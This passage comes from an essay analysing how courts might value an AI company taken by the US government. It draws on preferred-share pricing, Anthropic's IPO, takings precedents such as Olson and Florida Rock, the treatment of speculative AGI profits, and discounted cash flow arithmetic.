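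In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect for 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They used the companies' legal filings to work out what each class of share would receive if the company did well or badly. They then modelled the range of possible outcomes and found the total company value at which the newest shares would be worth what investors had paid. Reported valuations were on average 48% above that value, and 14 were more than double it. By this measure, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

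Some investors had negotiated much more than their money back. In 2014, the payments company Square sold shares at $15.46 each, which gave it a headline value of $6 billion, and promised the buyers extra shares if it later went public at too low a price. It listed at $9 a year later and had to hand over the extra shares. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that Square was really worth about $2.2 billion at the time of the 2014 round.

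The study does not justify dividing OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation by 1.48 to get $845 billion, as a government expert might propose. Its average covers much smaller companies with very different contracts, and the results depend on assumptions about how risky each company was and how its investors would eventually sell.

OpenAI's new preferences, if the round has any, are also small beside the company's total value. If somebody bought OpenAI for $625 billion, half the headline valuation, the new investors' 0.9% would be worth about $5.5 billion, and a preference would raise that to $11 billion. The difference would cost the other shareholders less than 1% of the sale price, so a court that knew what the whole company was worth could divide the money among the share classes without worrying much about this round.

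But the headline can be wrong even when the preference is small. If the company in the example had sold one preferred share instead of ten, for $10, the headline would still be $1,000 and the company would still be worth $550. The buyer would have paid $10 for a safe claim, which is poor evidence of the value of the 99 risky ones.

The gap narrows if investors do not expect to use their protection. Preferred shares normally turn into ordinary shares when a company goes public, and the preference then disappears. OpenAI plans to list in the first half of 2027, so a buyer confident of that date would have paid little extra for a preference. A promise like Square's would still be worth extra, because it protects investors in the listing itself. A court would need to read the contracts before adjusting the price in either direction.

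### What ordinary shares sell for

Employees usually hold ordinary shares or similar rights without a liquidation preference, so the prices they sell at are useful evidence. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their holdings at a valuation of $500 billion. If employees sold ordinary shares in the same month that investors bought preferred shares, a court could compare the two prices to see directly what the extra rights were worth.

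These sales are also imperfect evidence of value. The company typically decides who may sell, how much and to whom, and often negotiates the price. Employees may accept too little because they want to buy a house or don't know when they will next be able to sell. Buyers may pay too much because they have no other way to invest in a popular company.

Private companies also value their ordinary shares for tax purposes. Under section 409A of the tax code, employees can face extra tax if they receive options to buy shares at less than the shares' market value on the grant date. Companies therefore hire appraisers, usually at least once a year. The appraisers often start from the latest funding round and subtract something because ordinary shares lack preferences and are hard to sell. The government could point out that the company itself had relied on the lower figure.

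Shareholders would answer that everyone involved wanted that figure to be low, because a low value lets employees buy shares cheaply. The appraisal is also meant to price a small holding that its owner can't easily sell. Multiplying that price by the total number of shares wouldn't give the value of the company, for much the same reason that it wouldn't with the price of a preferred share.

### Anthropic's public price

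Anthropic's offering avoids several of these problems. The company published its accounts, and large numbers of investors could bid. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, then sold about 980 million at $83, for $81.3 billion. Institutions had placed orders worth about $400 billion, though investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only some of them.

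Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock at the same price. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that this stock carries no votes. The companies still agreed to pay the full $83, which suggests that an ordinary vote at Anthropic is worth very little, but some of them also do business with Anthropic and may have had other reasons to invest.

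At $83 a share, a value of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, so the public offering covered 5.4% of the company. The total rises to about 8% with the private sale and the 147 million extra shares that, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic sold under an option to enlarge the offering. The 18 billion is a "fully diluted" count, which includes shares that people have a right to receive but do not hold yet. If the government took the company at $83 a share, an employee with an option to buy a share at $50 would lose $33, plus something for the chance of a further rise. Paying $83 for every share in the count would therefore be too much.

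The share count also affects comparisons over time. In May, Anthropic sold shares privately at a valuation of $965 billion. Its headline valuation had risen about 55% by November, but Stanciuc puts the rise in the share price at about 41%. The rest came from an increase in the number of shares. A court should use the share price rather than the headline valuation, because a shareholder's loss depends on the price of each share.

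Even a public price can be wrong when few shares are for sale. For example, 100 investors might each want one share, with the most optimistic willing to pay $100, the next $99, and so on down to $1. If the company sells five shares, it can charge $96 each. If it sells 50, it can charge only $51, although no investor has changed their mind about the company. The economist Edward Miller described this effect in 1977. Pessimists could correct the price by borrowing shares and selling them, but they may not find enough shares to borrow.

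The best-known example is Palm, a maker of handheld computers. In March 2000, its parent company 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to investors and said it would later give the rest to its own shareholders, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at about $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth more than $140, but it closed at about $82. In a 2003 study, Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler calculated that investors were in effect valuing the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with plenty of cash, at less than zero.

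Anthropic also sold about 5% of its shares, but its case differs from Palm's. Palm's price was plainly too high because it contradicted 3Com's, while no other price contradicts Anthropic's. Selling $81 billion of shares also required many more buyers than the most enthusiastic few. Opinions of Anthropic's value still varied widely. Early expectations were around $2 trillion, while one shareholder reportedly suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion, according to Deutscher.

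After a listing, lock-up agreements stop employees and early investors from selling for a period, often about six months, and the supply of shares usually grows when they end. A 2001 study of 1,948 lock-ups by Laura Field and Gordon Hanka found that share prices fell by about 1.5% on average when the lock-ups ended. Buyers generally know the date in advance and allow for it. The distortion therefore seems small for a typical company, but the average is a weaker guide to a company with more than a trillion dollars of shares still to come onto the market.

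The offering price may also have been too low. Banks tend to price new shares below what they expect them to trade at. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

### One share and all the shares

Investors who bought Anthropic at $83 showed what they would pay for a small holding. Nobody has offered $1.5 trillion for the company, and the government could argue that the price would collapse if all the shareholders tried to sell at once. Federal estate tax rules accept a version of this argument, allowing a lower value when someone dies owning a block of shares too large to sell quickly without lowering the price.

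The argument is much weaker when the government takes every share. Suppose it floods a valley to make a reservoir and has to pay for 1,000 houses. Each owner could have sold at the normal price before the project, so each has lost that amount, even though prices would have crashed if all 1,000 had put their houses up for sale on the same day. The shareholders are in the same position. Only the taking forces them to give up their shares together, so the government should not get a discount for taking so many.

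A founder with $20 billion of shares is a harder case, because the founder could not have sold them all at the market price in one day even without a taking. The government might ask for a discount on such large blocks, and another on shares still under a lock-up. Both discounts would probably be modest, since a seller could spread the sales over months and lock-ups end. The owners could argue for a control premium, which would raise the price.

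### When courts give up on market value

These prices are imperfect, but the Supreme Court lets courts depart from market value only when that value is too difficult to find or when paying it would cause "manifest injustice" to the owner or the public. Two cases show how narrow these exceptions are.

In United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land (1979), the government wanted three non-profit summer camps along the Delaware River, owned by a Lutheran church body, for a recreation project. The government offered $485,400. The church asked for about $5.8 million, the cost of building equivalent camps elsewhere. The figures differed partly because new camps would have to meet regulations from which the old ones were exempt. A jury valued the camps at $740,000, and the Supreme Court held that the church was entitled to market value, not replacement cost.

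Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that market value may be impossible to find when a kind of property, such as roads or sewers, is "so infrequently traded" that past prices can't predict the next one. He did not put camps in that category, because people bought and sold them, though not often. He also found that it was not unjust to leave out the benefit of the old exemptions, which a buyer could not have acquired.

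In United States v. 50 Acres of Land (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Duncanville, Texas, should get the market value of a landfill the government had taken for a flood control project, not the cost of replacing it. The city had spent more than $1.2 million on a new landfill at a larger site. The jury found that the old one had a market value of $225,000 and that a reasonable substitute would cost about $724,000. The Court reasoned that there was a fairly robust market in landfills and that the city's duty to replace its own did not make market value an unjust measure.

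Anthropic clearly falls outside the first exception, because investors trade its shares every day. OpenAI's shares change hands much less often, but its funding rounds and employee sales seem to provide at least as much of a market as there was for summer camps. The exception fits better if the government takes only a model's weights. Companies sell access to their leading models but rarely, if ever, sell the weights outright, so a court might find no past sales on which to base a price.

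Either side could try the second exception. The government might argue that making taxpayers pay bubble prices would be unjust, and it could quote the investor who told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble". But the government uses market prices when it taxes people who sell or inherit shares, whether or not the market is in a bubble. Shareholders might argue that a temporary slump had unfairly lowered their price. Property owners generally face that risk, though, and a bad month in the stock market is unlikely to qualify when Duncanville's duty to build a new landfill did not.

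The owners might not want an exception to the market-value rule, because the usual alternative is to pay them what a replacement would cost. Investors value an AI company mainly for what they hope it will earn, which may be far more than it would cost to build another.

A court can also reject a particular price without giving up on market value. If it distrusted OpenAI's funding round, it could start from Anthropic's share price instead. Pejic reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. At Anthropic's ratio of price to revenue, OpenAI would be worth about $880 billion. The government would argue for a lower figure because OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion that quarter, compared with roughly $567 million at Anthropic. The owners would argue for a higher one because of expected growth. Faisal reports that OpenAI has told investors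 to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times the figure for 2026.

Experts could easily differ by hundreds of billions of dollars on those adjustments, but that alone would not make market value too difficult to find. In the summer camps case, the jury's figure was 52% higher than the government's, and the Supreme Court still saw no reason to use another measure.

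## Do hoped-for AGI profits count, or are they too speculative?

Even with a reliable share price, a court would have to decide whether to compensate the owners for the part of that price that reflects hopes of AGI profits.

Suppose investors think an AI company has three possible futures. The numbers are invented, and each value is what that future would be worth today, discounted for the wait.

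| Future | Chance | Worth today | Chance × worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI arrives and the company keeps large profits from it | 10% | $7.7 trillion | $0.77 trillion |
| The company becomes a successful ordinary business | 50% | $0.8 trillion | $0.40 trillion |
| The company fails | 40% | $0.05 trillion | $0.02 trillion |
| Total | 100% | | $1.19 trillion |

The AGI outcome accounts for almost two-thirds of the price, although investors give it a one in ten chance. If a court counted it as zero and changed nothing else, $0.42 trillion would remain. But that treats the company as worthless in the one case where it succeeds spectacularly. A court could instead assume that the AGI outcome will not happen and share its 10% between the other two. This would raise their chances to about 56% and 44% and value the company at about $0.47 trillion. That figure is easier to defend, but the owners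 would still receive about $720 billion less than the full price.

The government would want to exclude the AGI outcome in one of these ways. The owners would want the market price, regardless of what investors hoped for when they paid it. Under a middle view, the owners would get what informed buyers would pay for a 10% chance of AGI profits, but not the $7.7 trillion the company would be worth if those profits were certain. With a good market price, the middle view and the owners' view both give $1.19 trillion. They give different amounts when there is no market price or the buyers were misinformed.

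### The government's case: a reservoir nobody could buy

The government would rely on the Supreme Court's *Olson v. United States* (1934), a dispute over land around Lake of the Woods, on the Minnesota-Canada border. Dams on the Canadian side had been raising the lake since 1898, and the water sometimes flooded the shore without the owners' permission. In a 1925 treaty, the United States agreed to allow flooding up to a fixed level on its side and to pay the landowners for it.

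In 1929 the government took the right to flood land belonging to three owners, who argued that they had lost part of a valuable reservoir. They offered to prove that the higher lake could add about 200,000 horsepower to power stations downstream, worth over $1 million a year. They also said that rival power companies would have bought the flooding rights if the government had not taken them. The trial judge kept this evidence from the jury and told jurors to value the land for farming and, for one owner, Olson, perhaps for fishing.

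| Owner | Claim | Jury's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olson | $16,563 | $490 |
| Karlson | About $44,000 | $880 |
| Brewster | $46,965 | $900 |

Karlson asked for $275 an acre, though he had bought most of the land eight years earlier for about $1.45 an acre. The Supreme Court upheld all three verdicts. Justice Pierce Butler set out the reasonable probability test, under which courts should leave out any value that depends on events that are possible but "not fairly shown to be reasonably probable". Otherwise, he wrote, "mere speculation and conjecture" would guide the price.

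Butler's wording helps the government. He was writing about "elements affecting value", so he seems to have accepted that a remote hope might raise the price, and he excluded it anyway. On that reading, shareholders would gain nothing by showing that buyers had paid for the hope of AGI profits. The test also covers "combinations of occurrences", and AGI profits depend on several. Somebody has to build AGI, the company has to be among the leaders when that happens, and it then has to avoid losing the profits to rivals, suppliers and taxes. Butler also wrote that courts should consider uses of land that are likely to be needed "in the reasonably near future", and the government could argue that AGI is further off than that.

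The government could also argue that paying for hoped-for profits is unfair to taxpayers, who, unlike the investors, did not choose to gamble. In the example, the public would pay about $720 billion for a bet with a 90% chance of losing, and the former shareholders would keep their money even if it lost.

But the government would also acquire the company's uncertain prospects, including the 10% chance of $7.7 trillion. Suppose a company owns the right to drill at a site with a 10% chance of holding $100 million worth of oil. Other oil companies might pay several million dollars for that right. If courts ignored 10% chances, the government could take the right without paying and keep any oil it found.

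The owners in *Olson* also had much weaker facts than an AI company would. No private buyer could have assembled the land for the reservoir. The Minnesota land below the treaty level was divided into about 850 parcels with more than 775 individual owners. Counting lenders and others with claims, a buyer would have had to deal with at least 1,225 people, and nobody knew the addresses of 401 of them. More than 700 people owned shoreland in Ontario, and land in about 40 Indian reservations could be sold only if a majority of the band's adult men agreed. Neither country could force a sale in the other. The reservoir was therefore valuable only to the governments creating it, and compensation does not include the taker's gain.

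An AI company can pursue AGI without buying land from hundreds of owners or persuading two countries to sign a treaty. It may fail, but it could keep trying if the government left it alone. Butler himself wrote that the prospect of demand for a profitable use counts "to the full extent" that it affects the property's market value while it is privately held.

He also approved of *Boom Co. v. Patterson*, an 1878 case about three small islands in the Mississippi. A company took them to build a boom, a barrier that holds floating logs. The jury valued the islands at $300 for other purposes and added $9,058.33 because they were well suited to a boom. The owner eventually accepted $5,500, and the Supreme Court upheld that award, even though almost all of it was for a use the owner had not yet made of the islands. Unlike in *Olson*, the owner or another private buyer could have built the project.

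### The owners' case: coal and swampland

Butler had also written one of the owners' best authorities, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New River Collieries Company* (1923). Between September 1919 and February 1921, after the fighting in the First World War had ended, the Navy used a wartime statute to requisition more than 60,000 tons of the company's coal at Hampton Roads, Virginia. Foreign firms were competing for coal, and export prices were considerably higher than domestic ones. The president set a price, the company sued for more, and a jury agreed with the company.

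The government had wanted to show the coal's "real" value, meaning its production cost plus a reasonable profit. Butler held that this evidence was irrelevant. Sellers had sold about 36 million tons in the open market over the period, and the company could have sold its own coal there at the export price, so that price was just compensation.

Shareholders would argue that a court would make the same mistake if it excluded AGI from the price of an AI company, because it would replace what buyers paid with an official view of what they should have paid. The comparison is imperfect because most coal buyers presumably wanted fuel, and the Court did not have to consider a price based largely on hope.

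The Florida Rock litigation comes closer, because it involved a land market in which most buyers were speculating. In 1972 a mining company, Florida Rock Industries, bought 1,560 acres of wetland west of Miami for about $1,900 an acre, to dig out the limestone. In 1980 the Army Corps of Engineers refused it a permit to mine 98 of those acres. The company sued, arguing that the refusal was a taking, and the outcome depended largely on what the land was still worth.

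Unusually, the government wanted a high value for the land, because Florida Rock would then have lost less. Its appraiser valued the whole tract at $5,466,000, or about $3,500 an acre, by assuming that investors would buy land they could not mine, hoping the rules would change. Florida Rock replied that anyone who paid a substantial price for such land was a victim of fraud or self-deception. The trial judge agreed, held that possible sales to such investors were too speculative to count, and awarded the company $1,029,000.

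The Federal Circuit overturned the award in *Florida Rock Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1986). Judge Philip Nichols wrote that a court must not make its own guesses about uses so improbable that nobody would invest in them, but that it may consider a market of investors "who are real but are speculating in whole or major part". Somebody had offered Florida Rock $4,000 an acre. Nichols wrote that a buyer who bets that the rules will change may be a speculator but "is not on that account a gull", meaning a dupe.

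At the next trial, the company surveyed people who had bought land nearby and concluded that almost none of them knew enough about wetland rules to count as informed buyers. The judge accepted this and valued the land at $500 an acre. The Federal Circuit overturned that decision too, in *Florida Rock Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1994). The survey had found 240 sales between 1971 and 1987, with an average price of $6,100 an acre in 1980. About 80% of the buyers had bought as an investment, and buyers planned to hold the land for nine or ten years on average. The court held that an appraiser may discard an odd sale, such as a fraud or a deal between related companies, but not a whole market, and that a judge may not replace a well-supported market price with a personal view of what makes a wise investment.

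An investor who buys AI shares hoping for AGI is much like someone who bought Florida wetland hoping for looser rules. It would be awkward for the government to call such investors too speculative after persuading the Federal Circuit that the wetland buyers were not. Owners normally sue the United States for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, and the Federal Circuit hears the appeals, so these rulings would probably bind the trial judge.

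The government could still distinguish them. The Federal Circuit was deciding how much value property retained after a regulation, not what to pay for property the government had acquired, and it cannot overrule the Supreme Court's decision in *Olson*. But the 1986 opinion suggests that the two cases can be reconciled by treating an event as too remote if nobody would invest money in it. The buyers in Anthropic's public offering invested about $81 billion. Some of that was for the business Anthropic already has, but its investors did not regard AGI as too remote to pay for.

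### Why an investor in pepper got nothing for waiting

The owners could damage their own case by asking for too much, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp* (1950) illustrates. Commodities Trading began buying black pepper in 1933 as a long-term investment, planning to sell when prices rose. Pepper prices had moved in fairly regular cycles for about 75 years, because growers neglected their crops when prices were low and new plants took about four years to bear.

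In 1944 the War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of the company's 17 million pounds of pepper. Wartime controls capped the price at 6.63 cents a pound. The company asked for 22 cents, and the Court of Claims awarded 15. That figure included "retention value", an allowance for what the company could have got by holding the pepper until the controls ended.

The Supreme Court cut the award from about $114,000 to about $50,000 by limiting it to the ceiling price. Justice Hugo Black wrote that in 1944 nobody knew how long the war or the controls would last, or how far prices would rise afterwards. Predictions about the war and the controls were "guesses, not informed forecasts". He also worried that retention value would reward owners who refused to sell in wartime. Two justices dissented on other points, but neither defended retention value. The company's forecast proved right when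 the controls ended in 1946 and pepper sold for 50 to 60 cents a pound or more, but the company received nothing extra.

The case does not rule out compensation for hoped-for AGI profits. The government could argue that it does, because 75 years of price cycles were not enough and nobody has ever sold AGI. But price controls had removed the free market in which a buyer could have paid for the chance of a price rise, and Black thought the needs of a wartime economy justified using the ceiling price. He also noted that in ordinary times market value may be higher "because a buyer anticipates future rises in prices".

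The law compensates shareholders for hoped-for AGI profits only to the extent that the market price already reflects them. If investors value a company at $1.19 trillion, including $770 billion for the chance of AGI profits, its shareholders can't claim more on the ground that they would have held their shares until AGI arrived, because that would pay them twice for the same chance.

### The middle view: paying for the chance

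Appraisers routinely deal with uncertain futures when they value land that a town might rezone. Suppose a farm is worth $1 million as farmland and would be worth $5 million if the town allowed housing. If the chance of rezoning is 50%, a buyer might pay up to $3 million, less a discount for the wait and the risk. The appraiser should not use $5 million, because the town has not rezoned the land, or $1 million, because no sensible owner would sell for that.

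The appraisal standards that the Department of Justice publishes for federal land purchases make a similar distinction. An appraiser may conclude after investigating that land has a probability of being rezoned, but may not assume it. The standards define market value as the cash amount for which "in all probability the property would have sold". Butler used nearly the same phrase in *Olson* for the price a willing buyer and seller would have reached. Shareholders could argue that a price can meet this definition even when AGI is improbable. In the example, the company may be almost certain to sell for about $1.19 trillion.

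The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Almota Farmers Elevator & Warehouse Co. v. United States* (1973). The company had operated a grain elevator in Washington state since 1919, on land it leased from a railway. In 1967 the government began proceedings to take the lease for a dam project. The lease had seven and a half years left and the company had no right to renew it, so the government offered to pay for the use of the buildings only for those years. The Court held, five to four, that the company should receive what a buyer would have paid, given that the railway might or might not renew the lease. The two sides had already agreed on an award of $274,625 if the company won on this point, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals' decision in *United States v. Acres of Land More or Less in Whitman County*.

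Justice William Rehnquist objected that the majority was paying for a mere expectation while claiming to pay for buildings. The government could say the same about AGI, which no shareholder owns, but shareholders do own their shares and would be asking only for the price of those. The government still has two better arguments after *Almota*. The first is that renewal in that case was likely, because the railway had kept renewing for almost 50 years and had good reason to continue. The second comes from *United States v. Fuller*, also decided in 1973, in which the U.S. Supreme Court cautioned that the government does not always have to pay for an element of value just because a buyer would.

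In June 2026, the Federal Circuit dealt with a less likely event in *Loveridge v. United States*, which concerned three Oregon properties crossed by a railway corridor. In 2016, a federal order opened the way for a hiking and cycling trail along the corridor. The owners valued their land as if the trail already existed in its most damaging form. But in 2016 nobody knew when, where or whether anyone would build it, and the trial court found that construction was improbable.

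Quoting the 1986 Florida Rock opinion, the Federal Circuit held that a valuation may consider known possibilities that "are not certain to occur", so a court need not ignore a trail because it is improbable. The correct measure was the land's market value in 2016, given the uncertainty at the time. The owners received nothing because they had no evidence that their property's market value had fallen. Under this approach, AI shareholders would need to prove with reasonable certainty what buyers were paying for the chance of AGI. They would not need to prove that AGI was coming. The court described reasonable certainty as "more than a guess, but less than absolute exactness".

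The middle view still leaves open whether some chances are too small to count. In rezoning cases, courts often ask first whether the change is reasonably probable, and let the owner claim for the chance only if it is. A 10% chance might fail that test. *Olson* gives no number, and any fixed cut-off would produce strange results. A court that ignored chances below 20% would value the company in the example at $0.47 trillion if the chance of the AGI outcome were 19%, but at $1.91 trillion if it were 20%. If the court counted only outcomes that were more likely than not, none of the three would qualify.

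A court would also struggle to work out how much of a real share price comes from AGI, because investors rarely say how much of the price they pay is for AGI. One investor might value the company at $1.19 trillion using the three futures in the example. Another might expect no AGI profits, but see a 60% chance of a business worth $1.95 trillion and a 40% chance of failure. Both would pay about the same price. To remove the value of AGI, a court would have to decide which investor was typical, which would involve more speculation than accepting the price and could change the award by hundreds of billions of dollars.

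A court would therefore probably count hoped-for AGI profits if a well-supported market price already reflected them. The government would have a better chance of excluding them if the company had no such price, because the owners would then need forecasts to prove what the profits were worth. The Supreme Court could also read *Olson* more strictly than the Federal Circuit does.

### What AGI forecasts could prove

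In *New River Collieries*, the Court gave no weight to contracts for the future delivery of coal, because current prices were available. A court might treat AGI forecasts the same way if the company's shares traded every day. It would need the forecasts more for a private company, or for an AI business inside a larger company.

Shareholders would probably cite Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. On 25 November, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally estimated it at 65% (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). By "Minimal AGI", he means roughly an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can.

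The government would prefer to cite *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May, the institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting other events.

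These forecasts look about 20 years apart, but much of the gap could come from the definitions. An AI that matched an ordinary person at most mental work might meet Legg's definition but miss the panel's milestone because it still did worse than the best tax lawyers, so both forecasts could be right. The panel's answers were also about six months older, which matters in a fast-moving field. However, Legg is one person, and he helped found a company that is trying to build AGI. A court would have reason to give more weight to a panel, if the panel had answered the right question.

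The example depends on when AI could produce profits worth $7.7 trillion today, which may not be when it reaches either milestone. A company could earn enormous sums from AI that did most office work well, long before its AI beat the top tenth of every profession. It could also build an AI that met Legg's definition and earn little from it because several rivals had done the same.

The 10% in the example is therefore the chance that AGI arrives in time to affect the price, multiplied by the chance that this company keeps large profits if it does. Investors would reach 10% if they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in time and this company had a 20% chance of keeping large profits if it did. The table varies these two numbers and divides the remaining probability between the other futures in the same proportions as before.

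| Chance that AGI arrives | Chance that this company then keeps large profits | Combined chance | Value of the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | $1.19 trillion |
| 65% | 20% | 13% | $1.41 trillion |
| 65% | 5% | 3.25% | $0.70 trillion |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | $0.76 trillion |

Near these values, each percentage point on the combined chance adds about $72 billion. Even an owner who convinced the court to accept Legg's 65% could receive much less than $1.19 trillion if the government showed that competition would wipe out most of the profits. The government's best strategy might be to accept that AGI was coming but deny that this company would make large profits from it.

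In a 2004 study, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices. That average is a poor guide to any one company's share, and 2.2% of the benefits of AGI could still be a vast sum. But it is a reason not to assume that if AI transforms the economy, the shareholders of one lab will own much of the gain.

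The owners would need evidence about the company itself, such as its market share, its profit margins and how quickly rivals copy its models. If jhallard is right that rivals overtake any model within a quarter, a lead today is weak evidence of large profits in ten years. The owners could reply that customers tend to stay with a supplier whose software they have built into their work, and that a lab with a lead in AI research might use its own models to extend that lead.

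For either probability, the court should ask what informed buyers believed on the valuation date. A mistaken forecast could still help establish the price if investors had reasonably relied on it, but even an excellent forecast would be of little use if nobody had seen it.

### What a bubble would change

Suppose the government had strong evidence that AI shares were in a bubble, and that a sober estimate of the combined chance was 2%, not 10%. On otherwise the same assumptions, the company would be worth about $0.61 trillion. If its share price valued it at $1.19 trillion, should the court use the lower figure?

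Under the Florida Rock decisions, hoped-for AGI profits are probably not too speculative to count. The 1994 court would not let a judge discard a whole market because its buyers were speculating. *Olson* also helps the owners. In that case, Butler recognised that owners may have bought for less than their property was worth, or paid "a speculative and exorbitant price", but he held that the public should neither take the benefit of an owner's bargain nor carry its burden. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at $83 would receive $150 if that was the market price when the government took them, or $30 if the price had fallen to that level by then.

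Some buyers in a bubble don't expect the company to earn much and plan only to resell to somebody more optimistic. The price they pay would still count, as long as the later buyers were real, because an owner could have sold to those later buyers too and has lost that chance.

Evidence of a bubble would matter more if it showed that buyers had their facts wrong. Thinking AGI is likely is an opinion, even if most experts disagree, but a buyer who thinks a company has $70 billion of annualized revenue when it has $50 billion is misinformed, and the price they pay is weaker evidence of fair market value. The 1994 Florida Rock court treated the market as valid although most buyers knew little about the wetland rules. But those buyers planned to hold the land for about a decade, by which time the rules might have changed, whereas a company's current revenue affects what its shares are worth immediately.

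A bubble would do the most damage to owners whose business had no market price of its own. An expert valuing an AI business inside a larger company, for example, might start from Anthropic's share price. The Florida Rock decisions protect a market in which the owner could actually have sold. They give less protection to an estimate that borrows another company's price and assumes investors would have been as enthusiastic about this one. The government's 2% would then be relevant as evidence of what an informed buyer would have thought of this business. The owners would answer that professional investors had studied Anthropic's accounts and still paid a price that implied a chance much higher than 2% for Anthropic, a close rival.

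A government that was sure AI prices were a bubble could also wait for them to fall, as Schneier and Sanders in effect propose. But if AGI came to seem nearer while it waited, the price would probably be higher.

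## How would experts turn AGI forecasts into a sum of money?

If an AI business had no market price of its own, experts would have to estimate what a buyer would pay for it. They would probably use discounted cash flow, a method that forecasts future profits and converts them into their value today. A dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar now because the owner has to wait for it and may never get it. The discount rate is the yearly markdown for that delay and risk.

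### From a distant profit to a price today

The expert first forecasts how much cash the business will have left each year after paying its costs and investing in its growth. The expert then marks down each year's figure according to how far off it is, and adds up the results:

V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ + T/(1 + r)ⁿ

V is the value today. C₁ is the cash forecast for year 1, C₂ is the cash forecast for year 2, and so on up to year n, the last year the expert forecasts in detail. The discount rate is r. T, the terminal value, is what the business will be worth at the end of year n. If cash grows at a steady yearly rate g after that, T equals the cash forecast for year n + 1 divided by (r − g).

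In the three-outcome example, the AGI outcome was worth $7.7 trillion today. An expert could get that figure by assuming that the owners would receive $20 trillion ten years from now and discounting that sum at 10% a year. Ten years of growth at 10% multiplies money by 2.59, and $20 trillion divided by 2.59 is $7.7 trillion. At 15%, the same $20 trillion is worth $4.9 trillion today, and at 25% it is worth $2.1 trillion. If the AGI outcome has a 10% chance, it would add $0.77 trillion to the company's price at the 10% discount rate, $0.49 trillion at 15% and $0.21 trillion at 25%.

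The $20 trillion would itself be an estimate of what later profits would be worth. At a 10% discount rate and 3% growth, it implies profits of about $1.4 trillion a year, roughly a third of what all US corporations earned in 2025. An expert who switched to a 15% discount rate would also have to recalculate the $20 trillion. The same profits would then be worth $11.7 trillion in ten years and $2.9 trillion today, rather than the $4.9 trillion that comes from discounting the original $20 trillion at 15%.

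The date matters as much as the rate. This table shows what a 10% chance of $20 trillion adds to the price today.

| Discount rate | Money arrives in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $1.24 trillion | $0.77 trillion | $0.30 trillion |
| 15% | $0.99 trillion | $0.49 trillion | $0.12 trillion |
| 25% | $0.66 trillion | $0.21 trillion | $0.02 trillion |

Shane Legg's forecast of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 would support roughly the five-year column, which allows some time for profits to follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave medians of 2047 and 2050, which would support the last column or a lower figure.

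An expert should average the present value across all the possible dates rather than use only the median date. Suppose the money is equally likely to arrive in five years or in fifteen. The average wait is ten years, but at a 10% discount rate the average present value is $8.6 trillion, not $7.7 trillion, because arriving five years early adds more value than arriving five years late removes. The owners would therefore want the court to see the full range of a forecaster's dates, including a small chance that AGI comes very soon.

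### Counting failure twice

Investors in start-ups often aim for returns of 25% a year or more on each company, to make up for the many that will fail. They expect to earn less than that on average. A discount rate taken from this target therefore already includes the chance of failure.

An expert who applies such a rate to a forecast that already allows for failure counts the same risk twice. In the example, the expert could multiply $20 trillion by the 10% chance of success and discount the $2 trillion at 10% a year, which gives $0.77 trillion. Or the expert could discount the full $20 trillion at about 38% a year, a rate high enough to cover the 90% chance of failure, which also gives $0.77 trillion. Multiplying by 10% and then discounting at 38% gives $0.077 trillion, a tenth of the right figure.

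An expert who has already allowed for the chance of failure may still be right to add something to the discount rate for risk. Investors pay less for shares that tend to fall when the rest of their savings fall, even if the average payoff is the same. If the government's expert multiplied the profits by a 10% chance of success and then used a 15% discount rate, the owners should ask what the extra five points in the rate were for.

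The Federal Circuit's *Energy Capital Corp. v. United States* (2002) shows how a court might value uncertain profits. In 1996 the US housing department agreed to let Energy Capital lend up to $200 million to owners of subsidized housing so they could replace expensive electric heating. The department cancelled the deal after five and a half months, before the company had completed any loans. It admitted breaking the contract but argued that a business that had never operated could not claim lost profits.

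The court refused to adopt that rule. A new venture may try to prove its profits with reasonable certainty, though it may find this hard. The trial judge had estimated what share of building owners and mortgage lenders would have agreed to take part and concluded that the company would have made the full $200 million of loans.

The parties then argued about the discount rate. The trial judge used 5.9%, the return on ten-year government bonds, because he thought precedent required a safe rate. The company's own expert had used 10.5%, starting from the return on funds that invest in mortgages. The government's expert wanted 25%, the average return at five specialized lending companies. The Federal Circuit chose 10.5%, because both experts had allowed for risk and the trial judge had found the 25% figure "far from credible". At those three rates, $20 trillion received in ten years would be worth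 $11.3 trillion, $7.4 trillion or $2.1 trillion today.

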